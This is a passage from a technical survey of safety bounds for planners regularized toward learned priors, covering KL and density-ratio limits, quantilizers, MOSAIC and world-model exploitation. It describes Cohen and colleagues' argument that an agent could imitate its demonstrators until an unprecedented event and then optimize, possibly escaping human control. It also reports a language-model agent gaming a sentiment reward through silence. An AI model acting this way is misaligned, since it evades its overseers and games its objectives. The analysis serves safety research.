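A planner that moves the mean of the noise by a vector m and keeps its spread has a KL divergence of ‖m‖²/2. The density ratio has no upper limit, but the harm does. If harmful trajectories have probability μ under the model, their probability after the shift is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ‖m‖),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. The worst case puts all the harmful inputs as far as possible in the direction of the shift, a consequence of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. The next table applies the formula to an input of 96 numbers and a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the model.

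| Shift in each number | Length of the whole shift | KL divergence | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.5 nats | 0.008% |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 3 nats | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 12 nats | 56% |
| 1 | 9.8 | 48 nats | Almost 100% |

A shift of half a standard deviation would be unremarkable in any single number, but the same shift in all 96 numbers removes nearly all the protection. A sampler that adds noise at each of eight steps needs 864 input numbers to produce a trajectory of 96 numbers, and a shift of 0.25 standard deviations in each input could raise the probability of the same harm to 99.5%.

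Changing the spread matters too. Suppose a single input z determines the swing. Negative values lead left of the glass, positive values lead right, and only those in a very narrow band around zero hit it. With the standard spread, shifting the mean can't raise the chance of a hit above 0.26%, because the band is already at the Gaussian's peak. If the planner keeps the mean at zero and shrinks the spread to 0.005, about half the samples hit the glass.

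Two other recent planners search over noise. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) does so because refining a policy's actions directly with MPPI can move them outside the policy's support. *VPFlow* (2026) claims that its search keeps planned actions on the "data manifold", the region occupied by recorded actions. This is plausible while the inputs resemble typical Gaussian noise. Inputs far from typical noise are unlike those the network was trained on, so its output may not resemble the recorded actions.

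### How MOSAIC steers a frozen model

*MOSAIC* describes a planner that adapts a frozen diffusion model to new obstacles and goals. It looks for a distribution q over the whole input u that minimizes

E_q[J_task] + λ KL(q‖p),

while keeping the averages of two other costs within budgets. J_phys measures violations of physical limits. J_sup, the *support cost*, measures how unusual a trajectory is, for example by its negative log-likelihood under a separate density model fitted to the training data. Each of these costs has a multiplier γ that rises when its average exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. For given multipliers, the best distribution is

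q*(u) ∝ p(u) exp(−(J_task + γ_phys J_phys + γ_sup J_sup)/λ).

The planner samples from its current proposal, decodes each sample into a complete trajectory, and multiplies the exponential factor by the ratio of p's density to the proposal's. The standard Gaussian therefore remains the reference in every round.

A single average would cause the same problem in noise space as among plans. In the example with one input number, averaging negative inputs for the left-hand route and positive inputs for the right-hand route gives an input near zero, which produces a path through the glass. MOSAIC therefore groups the decoded trajectories by route and keeps a separate Gaussian for each group, narrowing its spread if the mean is promising and widening it if the mean is poor. It also gives every group a minimum share of the samples, so a route that scores badly at first can recover.

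After the last round, MOSAIC decodes the mean of each group and returns the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies the budgets. The transferred bound no longer holds after this step, just as the original bound no longer holds when MPPI executes its weighted average. To keep the bound, an engineer could limit the shift, leave the spread unchanged and execute a decoded random draw.

### Why the KL penalty needed a support cost

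One experiment in *MOSAIC* comes closer than most to testing for harm that the cost function leaves out. A diffusion model had learned to find paths through mazes, and the planner had to avoid obstacles added only at test time. The cost function included these obstacles but not the maze walls, which only the learned prior represented. Each method produced 384 trajectories.

| Method | Success | Wall collisions | Distinct solutions |
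|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided diffusion model | 13.8% | 38.8% | 99.2% |
| Gradient guidance | 4.4% | 50.3% | 99.5% |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 90.9% | 7.6% | 55.7% |
| MPPI with one Gaussian over the input noise | 45.8% | 27.6% | 98.4% |
| MOSAIC without the support cost | 67.2% | 23.2% | 99.7% |
| MOSAIC | 80.7% | 3.9% | 99.5% |

Gradient guidance caused more wall collisions than no guidance, which is consistent with it pushing trajectories off the model's support. Feynman–Kac steering copies promising candidates during denoising and drops the others. It had few wall collisions without any support cost, perhaps because the frozen model still performed every denoising step. But many of its trajectories were near-duplicates.

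Without the support cost, 23.2% of MOSAIC's trajectories hit a wall, even though it still had a KL penalty. One possible explanation is that the reference, the unguided model, hit walls 38.8% of the time, so staying close to it couldn't make the planner safe. Even if the planner's density were capped at three times the reference's, every trajectory could still collide, because three times 38.8% is more than 100%.

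The decoded means may also have contributed. An input of 864 independent standard Gaussian numbers typically has a length of about 29. The average of ten nearly independent inputs has a length of about nine, and the chance of drawing an input that short is below 10⁻²⁶⁰. KL divergence between the two distributions is a poor measure of whether their means decode to ordinary trajectories, whereas the support cost checks the decoded trajectories directly.

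The support cost is also harder for a strong objective to override than a fixed penalty is. Under a fixed penalty, the planner can accept a higher KL divergence whenever the task cost falls enough to offset it, whereas the multiplier on the support cost keeps rising while the average support cost exceeds its budget. When J_sup is a negative log-likelihood, adding the support cost is equivalent to multiplying the reference by the density model raised to the power γ_sup/λ, so it acts as part of the reference. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

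The support cost could detect wall crossings because they were unusual in the training data. It would be less useful for a glass placed on a route people normally take, since a trajectory through the glass would look typical unless the density model accounted for the glass. On the other tasks, where the rest of the cost already covered the main ways to fail, removing the support cost changed success by less than three percentage points.

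| Task | Unguided model | Strongest competing method | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects in clutter | 19.6% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| Moving an arm around new obstacles | 46.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| The same, with an unfamiliar tool attached | 44.0% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Moving a box with two arms | 0% | 42.7% | 78.7% |

These gains also show how far the planner had to depart from its reference. Raising success on the maze task from 13.8% to 80.7% requires making successful trajectories at least 5.8 times as likely. On the box task, the unguided model failed in all 150 trials, so its true success rate was probably below 2%, which would make the factor about 40 or more. The reference for that task consists of two models trained on separate arms. Even if each arm's recordings were harmless, they would provide little information about what happens when both arms squeeze the same object.

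### Model-based diffusion uses no demonstrations

*Model-based diffusion* is a planning method that takes its denoising direction from the cost. In *Model-Based Diffusion for Trajectory Optimization*, Pan, Yi and colleagues (2024) start from Gaussian noise and denoise toward plans that follow the system's dynamics, satisfy the constraints and have high values of exp(−J/λ), where J is the cost. *Behavioral Score Diffusion* (2026) describes each denoising step as in effect a round of MPPI around the current estimate. The noise shrinks with each step, so the search starts wide and ends with small refinements. Pan and colleagues say this helps the search escape poor local solutions, and they report that the method outperformed PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, by 59%.

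*Adaptive Linear Path Model-Based Diffusion* (Shimizu and Tomizuka, 2026) simplifies the update to a rescaled version of MPPI's weighted average. *Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models* (Li and Chen, 2025) shows that diffusion models trained on data follow an update of the same form, but their target comes from the data, whereas MPPI's comes from the cost. *DFLAT* (2026) describes its denoising as training-free because it needs only cost evaluations.

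The target distribution in model-based diffusion weights feasible plans only by their cost, so the reference is flat. The initial noise is only a starting distribution. With the swing example's cost of v²/50 and λ = 1, the target is a Gaussian centred at 0 cm, the plan that goes straight through the glass.

*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa et al., 2025) adapts the method to a car merging into traffic. It uses a "dynamic prior distribution" suited to repeated replanning, but the target still comes from the planner's cost. The system also estimates how nearby people drive, and it uses those estimates to predict the other cars, not as a reference for its own behaviour.

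Engineers can add demonstrations to model-based diffusion. Pan and colleagues used recordings of human leg movements to make a simulated humanoid's motion look more natural, and rough routes from a simpler planner to guide a search through a maze. Before using a demonstration to estimate the denoising direction, they evaluate its likelihood under the cost-based target. A recording of a careful swing past a glass would therefore receive little weight if its cost were high, even if the extra distance kept the glass intact.

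## Whether a cloned distribution inherits its demonstrators' safety

When the reference distribution is a behaviour-cloned network or a diffusion model, the density-ratio bound limits the planner relative to that model, and relative to the demonstrators only if the model is about as safe as they are. Even a well-trained model can give noticeable probability to actions no demonstrator would take, and a planner searching for low-cost plans may find them.

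### Errors that training hardly penalizes

The demonstrator, the clone and the planner each have a distribution over plans, written τ, β and π respectively. Standard training raises the probability that the clone assigns to recorded actions, which makes KL(τ‖β) small. A KL penalty in the planner keeps KL(π‖β) small. But safety depends on KL(π‖τ), because the planner has to stay close to the demonstrator.

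*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the planner's and the demonstrator's KL divergences from the clone can both be tiny while the planner's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. The counterexample needs only one action, for example reaching through the glass, that the demonstrator never takes and that the clone and the planner both take with the same small probability, say 1%.

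| Divergence | What keeps it small | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(τ‖β), demonstrator to clone | Training | 0.01 nats |
| KL(π‖β), planner to clone | The planner's penalty | 0 |
| KL(π‖τ), planner to demonstrator | Nothing | Infinite |

The planner in this example only copies the clone. A 0.01-quantilizer with the same clone as its reference could break the glass every time without violating its bound.

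The training objective penalises a clone far more for ruling out something people do than for giving a little probability to things they never do. KL(τ‖β) would be infinite if the clone gave zero probability to something people do 1% of the time, but giving probability p to things people never do adds only −log(1 − p), or about p nats when p is small. To guarantee that this extra probability is at most one in 10,000, an engineer would need a divergence of about 0.0001 nats over the whole plan. Even then, a 100-fold increase could raise it to 1%. The engineer can't read such a small divergence off the training loss, because the loss also includes the unpredictability of the demonstrator's behaviour, which nobody knows exactly.

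Bounds on density ratios can be multiplied, so if the planner makes no plan more than C times as likely as the clone does, and the clone makes no plan more than D times as likely as the demonstrator does, then the planner makes no plan more than CD times as likely as the demonstrator does. But standard training of the clone puts no limit on D.

Cohen and colleagues also consider replacing the KL limit with one on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. This would be worse, even with a perfect clone, because a limit of 0.05 would let the planner put an extra 5% of its probability on the best-scoring plan, including one that people never choose. A finite KL limit at least rules out any plan that is impossible under the reference.

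Engineers can introduce behaviour that no demonstrator showed when they turn a clone's predictions into actions. In Carey's Hopper experiments, networks predicted a movement of −1, 0 or 1 for each joint, and the robot executed the expected value. If demonstrators moved a joint fully one way half the time and fully the other way the rest of the time, the robot would hold the joint still, which none of them did.

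Errors also grow over a long task, because one mistake can take the robot into a situation that no recording covers, where its next actions may also be wrong. Geiger and Straehle (2022) warn in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* that small learning errors can heavily affect long-term behaviour, and that pure imitation of drivers can produce unrealistically high collision rates. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews Ross and Bagnell's result that a clone with an error rate of ε per action in the demonstrator's situations can make up to T²ε errors over T actions. For a task of 100 actions and an error rate of one in 10,000, that limit is an average of one error per task, compared with 0.01 if errors didn't lead to further errors.

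### What a perfect learner can't rule out

More data reduces a clone's errors in familiar situations. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers unfamiliar ones and applies even to an ideal learner. When something happens for the first time, the recordings contain no example of how the demonstrator would respond, so the learner has to leave some probability on simple responses that the demonstrator would never choose. An optimizer can adopt one of those responses with only a modest increase in KL divergence.

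The ideal learner uses *Solomonoff induction*, which no computer can carry out exactly. The learner considers every computer program that might have produced the demonstrator's actions. It gives a program of ℓ bits an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight, and raises the weights of programs that predict the recorded actions well. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

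Take any program s that imitates the demonstrator. Now write a second program, s′, that behaves like s until some event E happens and then maximizes an objective U. As long as E has never happened, the two programs make identical predictions, so the recordings can't favour one over the other. If s′ is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s. Every program has such a counterpart, so at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight belongs to programs that start optimizing when E happens. For any sequence of actions a after the event,

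β(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) π*(a),

where π* is the optimizing policy. The density ratio of π* to β is therefore at most 2^Δ, and KL(π*‖β) is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. The extra length is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(x)) + d.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, and v is the expected score that π* must exceed, which can be any value below the maximum. ξ(x) is the probability the learner assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant for the search code.

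The amount of training data doesn't appear in this formula. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this benefit grows extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as the events, since reaching step one billion is unprecedented the first time it happens and "one billion" has a short description. An agent with a KL budget for its whole lifetime could imitate the demonstrator until such a moment, then use the budget to switch to π*.

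The danger depends on the kind of limit. Suppose Δ is 40 bits, which is probably too low for a program that includes a search algorithm, and the clone assigns the switch only the minimum probability, about one in a trillion.

| Limit on the planner | Highest probability of switching |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 28 nats | 100% |
| KL divergence of 5 nats | 20% |
| Density ratio of 148 (e⁵) | 1 in 7 billion |

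The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on KL budgets, but a much weaker one against relying on a density-ratio bound for a single choice. Ratio bounds multiply over successive decisions, so seven decisions with a limit of 100 each could allow the full 40 bits of improbability if it were spread evenly over them.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

To test whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, with Mixtral as its reference distribution, and Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. A second network, DistilBERT, scored the sentiment of each student reply from zero to one, and the agent's reward was the sum of the scores. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or word fragments.

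The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as developers of commercial language models do, but couldn't find a suitable strength. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then designed a network that limits the KL divergence over the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little.

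The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation of empty lines fits many replies into 256 tokens. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget at the start to establish the silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used little of the remaining budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small to do this fully, but they used most of it moving toward the same behavior.

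GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with the larger KL budget. Mixtral without further training has a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

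Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total divergence budget the same, which halved the divergence per token. Empty lines stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence, since behaviour can undergo a lasting change even when the average per token is low.

The agents may have moved further from people than from Mixtral, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure the divergence from people. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, that divergence exceeds the budget of 10 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The experiment also leaves part of the theorem's argument untested, because the argument requires behaviour that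 is simple because it is optimal, and silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that an optimizer can find an unusual, simple behaviour in an imitative model and make it dominant within a fairly tight KL budget.

### How much of this applies to a robot planner

A robot planner with a short horizon violates several of the theorem's assumptions. The ideal learner remembers its whole history, whereas the cloned policy in MBOP responds to the current state, so it can't represent a rule such as "after step one billion, start optimizing". It also can't use the planner's earlier odd actions to predict more of them, which is what kept the penalty for continued silence low with Mixtral. A two-second horizon gives the planner no incentive to wait for a rare event. If the planner executes one of 1,200 draws from the clone, those draws are very unlikely to include a plan with a probability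 of one in a trillion.

Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that could get near-maximal reward only by escaping human control. An arm whose cost is its distance to a button can't gain much that way within two seconds, but its low-cost plans can still cause ordinary harm, such as breaking a glass.

The problem of novelty still applies, and it can arise at far fewer than 40 bits. Suppose every recording shows people reaching round a glass, but a laptop is now in the robot's way. Two rules fit the recordings equally well. Under the first, people reach round every object and hit it only 0.1% of the time. Under the second, they reach round only glasses and would hit a laptop 95% of the time. If the clone gives these rules weights of 90% and 10%, it hits the laptop 9.6% of the time, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise that to 96%. If the first rule is true, the quantilizer would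 then hit the laptop 959 times as often as people would, even though it never exceeds ten times the clone's rate.

A neural network doesn't average over explicit rules like this, and its prediction for the laptop could be safer or much worse. The theorem gives a minimum for the probability that an ideal learner still assigns to bad behaviour, but there is no corresponding maximum for an ordinary network in an unfamiliar scene.

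### What a clean record can establish

Suppose an engineer inspects 18,685 recorded episodes, nearly five times as many as Carey had for Hopper, and finds no harm. If harm occurs independently in each episode with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^18,685. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.016%, which is therefore the 95% upper limit on the harm rate. A planner with a density-ratio bound of 100 could raise that limit to about 1.6%.

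Even this limit assumes that the episodes are independent and represent the situations the robot will meet. Carey and one student volunteer made the Hopper recordings in about four hours, so the recordings provide little evidence about other people. If the 18,685 episodes came from 20 kitchens, the engineer would have only 20 independent observations for a harm that depends on how a kitchen is arranged, and the people's usual movements could still be harmful in up to 14% of kitchens.

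The recordings also give a rough estimate of how often the robot will meet something new. If 187 of the 18,685 episodes are the only examples of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 1% of future episodes will probably be of a kind that isn't in the recordings. In those episodes, the clone has to extrapolate, as it did with the laptop.

The limit of 1.6 in 10,000 applies to the demonstrator that produced the recordings, not to the clone. In PRISM's block-pushing task, the demonstrator was itself a trained policy. A clone would need its own inspected trials, as a frozen reward-trained policy does.

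### When demonstrators make mistakes

Even a perfect clone copies its demonstrators' mistakes, and a planner then selects among them. In Carey's worst case, selecting the best-scoring fraction q of samples multiplies the demonstrators' average hidden loss by 1/q. Whether a particular mistake becomes more common depends on how it affects the score.

Suppose 1% of recorded reaches contain a fumble that wastes time, and another 1% contain a shortcut that passes close to the glass and breaks it one time in five. Fumbles score poorly on the planner's objective and shortcuts score well, so a 0.1-quantilizer discards all the fumbles and uses the shortcut 10% of the time. Breakages from shortcuts rise from 0.2% to 2% of reaches. An engineer watching the robot would see it move more smoothly and quickly than in the recordings, and might conclude that selection had made it more careful.

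A clone can also cause harm that no demonstrator caused, even if it reproduces the recorded movements in exactly the right proportions. In the earlier example, people carry full cups slowly and empty ones quickly. If half the cups are full and the camera can't see inside them, a perfect clone carries any cup, full or empty, quickly half the time. It therefore spills in 25% of episodes, although people never spilled anything. A quantilizer that keeps the fastest half of the clone's movements always moves quickly, so it spills every full cup. More recordings from the same camera wouldn't help, because the clone would still lack the information that people used to stay safe.

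### When the clone predicts too well

One objection to quantilizers is that a very accurate model of people may leave almost nothing to select from. If the model can predict a person's next action with near certainty, the best 1% of its distribution is practically the same as the rest. If it is less accurate, most of the variation in its predictions may come from its own errors, so selection would favour those errors over actions people might take.

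In the swing example, a careful person's swings vary by 5 cm between occasions. If swing length determines the cost, choosing from the shortest 1% reduces the average length by about 13 cm. If a better model also uses the person's posture and attention to predict each swing to within 0.2 cm, the same selection reduces the average by only about 0.5 cm.

A reply to this objection is that people often fail to take an action because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it bad. A designer could therefore vary the model's starting conditions slightly and use the resulting range of predictions as the reference. For a choice from a list, the designer could change the order or presentation of the options. For a physical task, the model could predict what the person would do in a slightly warmer room, or after thinking of a few random words.

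Such variations can also make decisions worse. Someone deciding whether to wear a jacket should respond to the real temperature, so predictions for a warmer room would mislead them. The reply accepts this and suggests that designers may need different variations for different kinds of task. Random differences in what people happen to think of can give a planner useful alternatives, but designers should avoid differences that reflect a hidden hazard, as in the cups example, because they let the planner ignore the hazard.

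### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that asks the demonstrator to act when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it:

ν_α(a) = min over plausible models m of m(a).

A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. When the models disagree, the minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. With the laptop in the way, the result is:

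| | Reaches round | Goes straight | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 99.9% | 0.1% | – |
| Second rule | 5% | 95% | – |
| Average, weighted 90% and 10% | 90.4% | 9.6% | – |
| Help-seeking imitator | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% |

The true demonstrator must be one of the imitator's candidate models. If its initial weight is w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it stays there, the imitator's probability of taking any action a, ν_α(a), is at most the demonstrator's, τ(a).

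This corrects the direction of the error. Cohen and colleagues call the new principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" and prove that a planner within a given KL divergence of ν_α is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. A density-ratio bound carries over too, so a planner that makes no plan more than C times as likely as ν_α does also makes no plan more than C times as likely as the demonstrator does. If the planner uses any remaining probability to ask a person to act, the factor rises to at most C + 1. In the laptop example, a 0.1-quantilizer using ν_α could choose the straight reach on its own at most 1% of the time, compared with up to 96% under the ordinary clone.

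Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator queries the demonstrator less often as it learns, because the expected sum of the cubes of its query probabilities is finite. They tested it on a made-up travel agency, where it had to learn one employee's restaurant recommendations for three demanding clients. It used 531,441 candidate models of the employee, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the employee about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client left.

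The theoretical limit is far looser than this result. With the toy example's settings, it allows the sum of cubes to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit over 32,768 steps. The limit grows with 1/α³, so a designer who sets α very low to keep the true demonstrator in the set may get only a very weak guarantee about the number of requests. Setting α also requires an estimate of w, and the paper gives no general method for obtaining one. Recordings could help, since a model that predicts them well starts with a higher weight.

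Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that it is also unrealistic to require one model to match the demonstrator exactly when the demonstrator is a person. No one knows how to compute a good approximation for large models either. They suggest that an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks, may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. If every network has learned to ignore laptops, the networks will agree and the robot won't ask for help.

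Deciding when to ask the expert is also difficult in practice. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that robots with a fixed uncertainty threshold asked for help too rarely when safety was at risk. The paper's method learns when to ask, and the demonstrations it requested were at least as informative as those collected under continuous human supervision.

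Asking for help also requires someone to be available to answer. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and studies agents that abstain from acting in unfamiliar situations. Abstaining only works if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a drone in the air. A car that makes 40 decisions a second can't wait for a person's answer, so it would need to ask well before a hazard or have a driver ready to take over.

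In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a different guarantee for agents that can ask a mentor for help, even when some mistakes are permanent. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero. The agent learns from the mentor's actions and doesn't need to observe the reward, so the result should also cover a harm that nobody wrote down, if that harm meets the same assumptions. The main assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of variables needed to describe a situation grows. Ignoring constants, reducing the bound on the average shortfall tenfold takes a million times as many steps with two variables and 10²² times as many with ten.

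*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) relies on the agent's own caution for safety. True rewards lie between zero and one, but the designers have the agent treat a very large negative reward as possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids untested schemes because it has much to lose. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing policy doesn't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has, but they leave computable versions to future work.

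All these methods limit what the agent can achieve by itself. A commenter in the online discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. The commenter argues that people can recognize a cure for malaria or a won game of chess even if they would never have thought of the steps. Another commenter replies that rewards also have to extrapolate from past experience, so imitation may not be fundamentally more limited, but adds that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. Cohen and colleagues accept a limit on performance and aim for agents that are somewhat better than people and avoid catastrophe. That limit may be high enough for a robot arm that has to press a button without breaking a glass.

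## Using a prior to keep plans where the world model is accurate

Even a prior that captures none of its demonstrators' care can help a planner, though more modestly. Learned world models predict best near their training data, so a prior fitted to the same data can keep the planner among plans whose outcomes the model predicts well. Farther from that data, the planner may choose a plan only because the model wrongly predicts that it will succeed. Higuera and colleagues give the example of a robot hand hovering just above a cloth. A world model that uses only camera images may predict that the cloth moves with the hand, so a robot told to wipe a table might only move its hand through the air.

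Researchers look for such mistakes by executing a plan and comparing its *predicted cost* with its *achieved cost*, which they compute in the same way from what actually happens. *PhyLatent* (2026) does this for single decisions by restoring a simulator to the moment of a failed choice and executing the candidates the planner had considered.

### How selection favours wrong predictions

Suppose every candidate plan has a true cost of 3, and the world model's errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

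| Candidates | Predicted cost of the chosen plan, error spread 0.5 | Predicted cost, error spread 0.1 | Achieved cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.85 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 2.68 | 3 |
| 9,000 | 1.09 | 2.62 | 3 |

Even when the model is right on average, the chosen plan tends to look better than it is, and this false advantage grows with the number of candidates. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Search or Scoring?* that for N candidates and an error spread of σ, it grows roughly as σ√(2 log N). MPPI's exponential weights have a similar effect. With unlimited samples, a plan drawn with these weights at temperature λ looks better than it is by σ²/λ on average. For σ = 0.5, that is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 0.25.

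The false advantage is harmless when all plans are equally good, but not when the unfamiliar ones are worse. Suppose familiar plans have a true cost of 3 and a prediction error spread of 0.1, while unfamiliar plans have a true cost of 4 and a spread of 0.5. A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost chooses an unfamiliar plan 2.5% of the time when it compares one plan of each kind, about 10% with ten of each, and about 98% with 1,000 of each. In this example, more search makes the result worse because the larger errors produce the lowest predicted costs.

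### When a longer search gives a worse plan

CEM and MPPI refine their samples instead of choosing from a fixed list. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of this refinement by executing the current plan after every round. In the Wall task, an agent must cross between two rooms through a door. With CEM and the latent world model DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds, while the achieved cost started to rise after round 11.

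Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimates how far an action moves the agent's position, and CEM exploits this by choosing actions that are too large. At round 10, the difference in achieved cost between two candidates was 85% of the difference the model predicted. By round 20 it was only 44%, so CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

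The problem is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, with the highest rate for MPPI on Wall. In the other six, the rate was at most 8%, and it was zero for CEM on a maze task called PointMaze.

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) had also found almost no difference between predicted and achieved cost for CEM on PointMaze. When they planned by gradient descent through the model, the predicted cost fell but the achieved cost hardly improved. They suggested that sampling is more robust to model error than gradient descent, but the results on Wall show that this robustness depends on the task and the model.

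Replanning also hides many of these failures. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans get worse. Planning a second time then raised CEM's success rate to 88%.

### Gaussian search compared with recorded plans

Jia and colleagues compared ordinary CEM, which starts from a generic Gaussian, with plans taken from demonstrations. They used 112 short tasks from Metaworld, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects. For each task, they retrieved recorded action sequences in which the hand started and ended in nearly the right places. The table shows median costs for DINO-WM. Success requires both the object and the hand to end within 5 cm of their goals.

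| Executed plan | Predicted cost | Achieved cost | Successes out of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of CEM's final candidates | 0.32 | 0.63 | 44 |
| Recorded sequence with the lowest predicted cost | 0.41 | 0.30 | 78 |
| Most similar recorded sequence, chosen without the model | 0.63 | 0.45 | 72 |
| Known solution | 0.58 | 0 | 112 |

The model predicted a lower cost for CEM's choice than for the known solution, but the cost achieved was about twice the prediction. The model was also far from accurate on recorded plans, but it overestimated their cost, which is the harmless direction. Part of the error was common to all the candidates for a task, so it didn't affect which plan was chosen. In a second benchmark, a simulated kitchen, Jia and colleagues found more directly that errors tended to grow as a plan's actions moved away from the nearest recording, although the relationship was only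 moderate for DINO-WM (a rank correlation of 0.39).

A search four times as large lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks, but lowered the achieved cost on only 48.

How recorded plans enter the search also matters. Adding 100 of them to CEM's final 300 candidates had almost no effect, because the model ranked one of them first in only one task. Man and colleagues also rank samples from a learned prior against Gaussian ones by predicted cost, so their prior would do little to stop the planner from choosing Gaussian samples whose cost the model badly underestimates. Using the recorded plans in CEM's first round instead raised successes from 45 to 88.

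However, starting from recorded behaviour works only if later rounds don't move the search to worse plans. Jia and colleagues showed this on a block-pushing task by storing DINO-WM's predictor at progressively lower numerical precision. A search that started from recorded plans succeeded 86 times out of 96 at full precision, 44 times at 5 bits and 6 times at 4 bits. Averaging the 30 most similar recorded plans, without using the model, succeeded 53 times at every precision.

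When the model is accurate, staying this close to the data hurts performance. On Wall, the average of recorded plans solved only 3 of 64 problems, because the recorded paths pass through the door at different times. CEM started from the same recordings solved 59. On Metaworld, the average solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with 100 for that kind of search. But the average relied on knowing where the hand should end up, and without this information it solved 13.

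Jia and colleagues attribute most of ordinary CEM's failures on Wall to too little search, because a scripted route through the door scored better under the model than any plan in CEM's final round. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' findings, since a planner can miss an excellent plan and also abandon a good one for one the model overrates.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from fixed logs, met the same problem earlier. Two methods from 2020 penalize unfamiliar situations. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated error from the predicted reward. If the estimate is never too low, the real return is at least as high as the penalized prediction. MOReL trains several models and treats situations where their predictions differ widely as unknown. It ends a simulated episode with a large penalty when the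 episode enters one of these situations. MBOP, from the same year, instead stays near the logs by sampling from a policy trained to imitate them.

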